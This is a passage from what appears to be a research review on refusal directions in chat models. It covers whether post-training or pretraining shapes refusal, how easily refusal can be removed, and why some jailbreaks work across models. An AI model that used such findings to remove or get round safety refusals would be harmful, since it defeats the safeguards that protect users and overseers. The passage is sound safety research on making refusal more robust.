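*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) offers evidence that post-training plays a large role in how models represent refusal. In a small OLMo 2 chat model, the activation changes caused by training on the first token of refusals explain the resulting refusal direction. Labunets links how easily refusal can be removed to training examples that begin in the same few ways, which concentrate the training updates in a few directions. Training on more varied openings spread the updates out and made refusal harder to remove.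 If this holds more widely, models from different developers could have similar refusal structures partly because their training examples use similar stock phrases.

Other evidence, including the danger features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Armstrong and colleagues' results with ordinary questions, points to pretraining. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, models from the same pretraining run agreed more than models from different runs, even when their safety data differed. So something in the base model must influence which jailbreaks will work after safety training. It could be an early form of the refusal mechanism, or just the way the model interprets unusual prompts.

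These findings are compatible if, as the Anthropic researchers suggested, post-training connects dangers learned in pretraining to refusal. Comparing the refusal directions of models built on one base model with different safety data would help separate the contributions of pretraining and safety data. Directions from the same base model and the same safety data are already nearly identical. If they were still nearly identical with different safety data, the base model would largely determine the direction, while a much lower similarity would point to the safety data.
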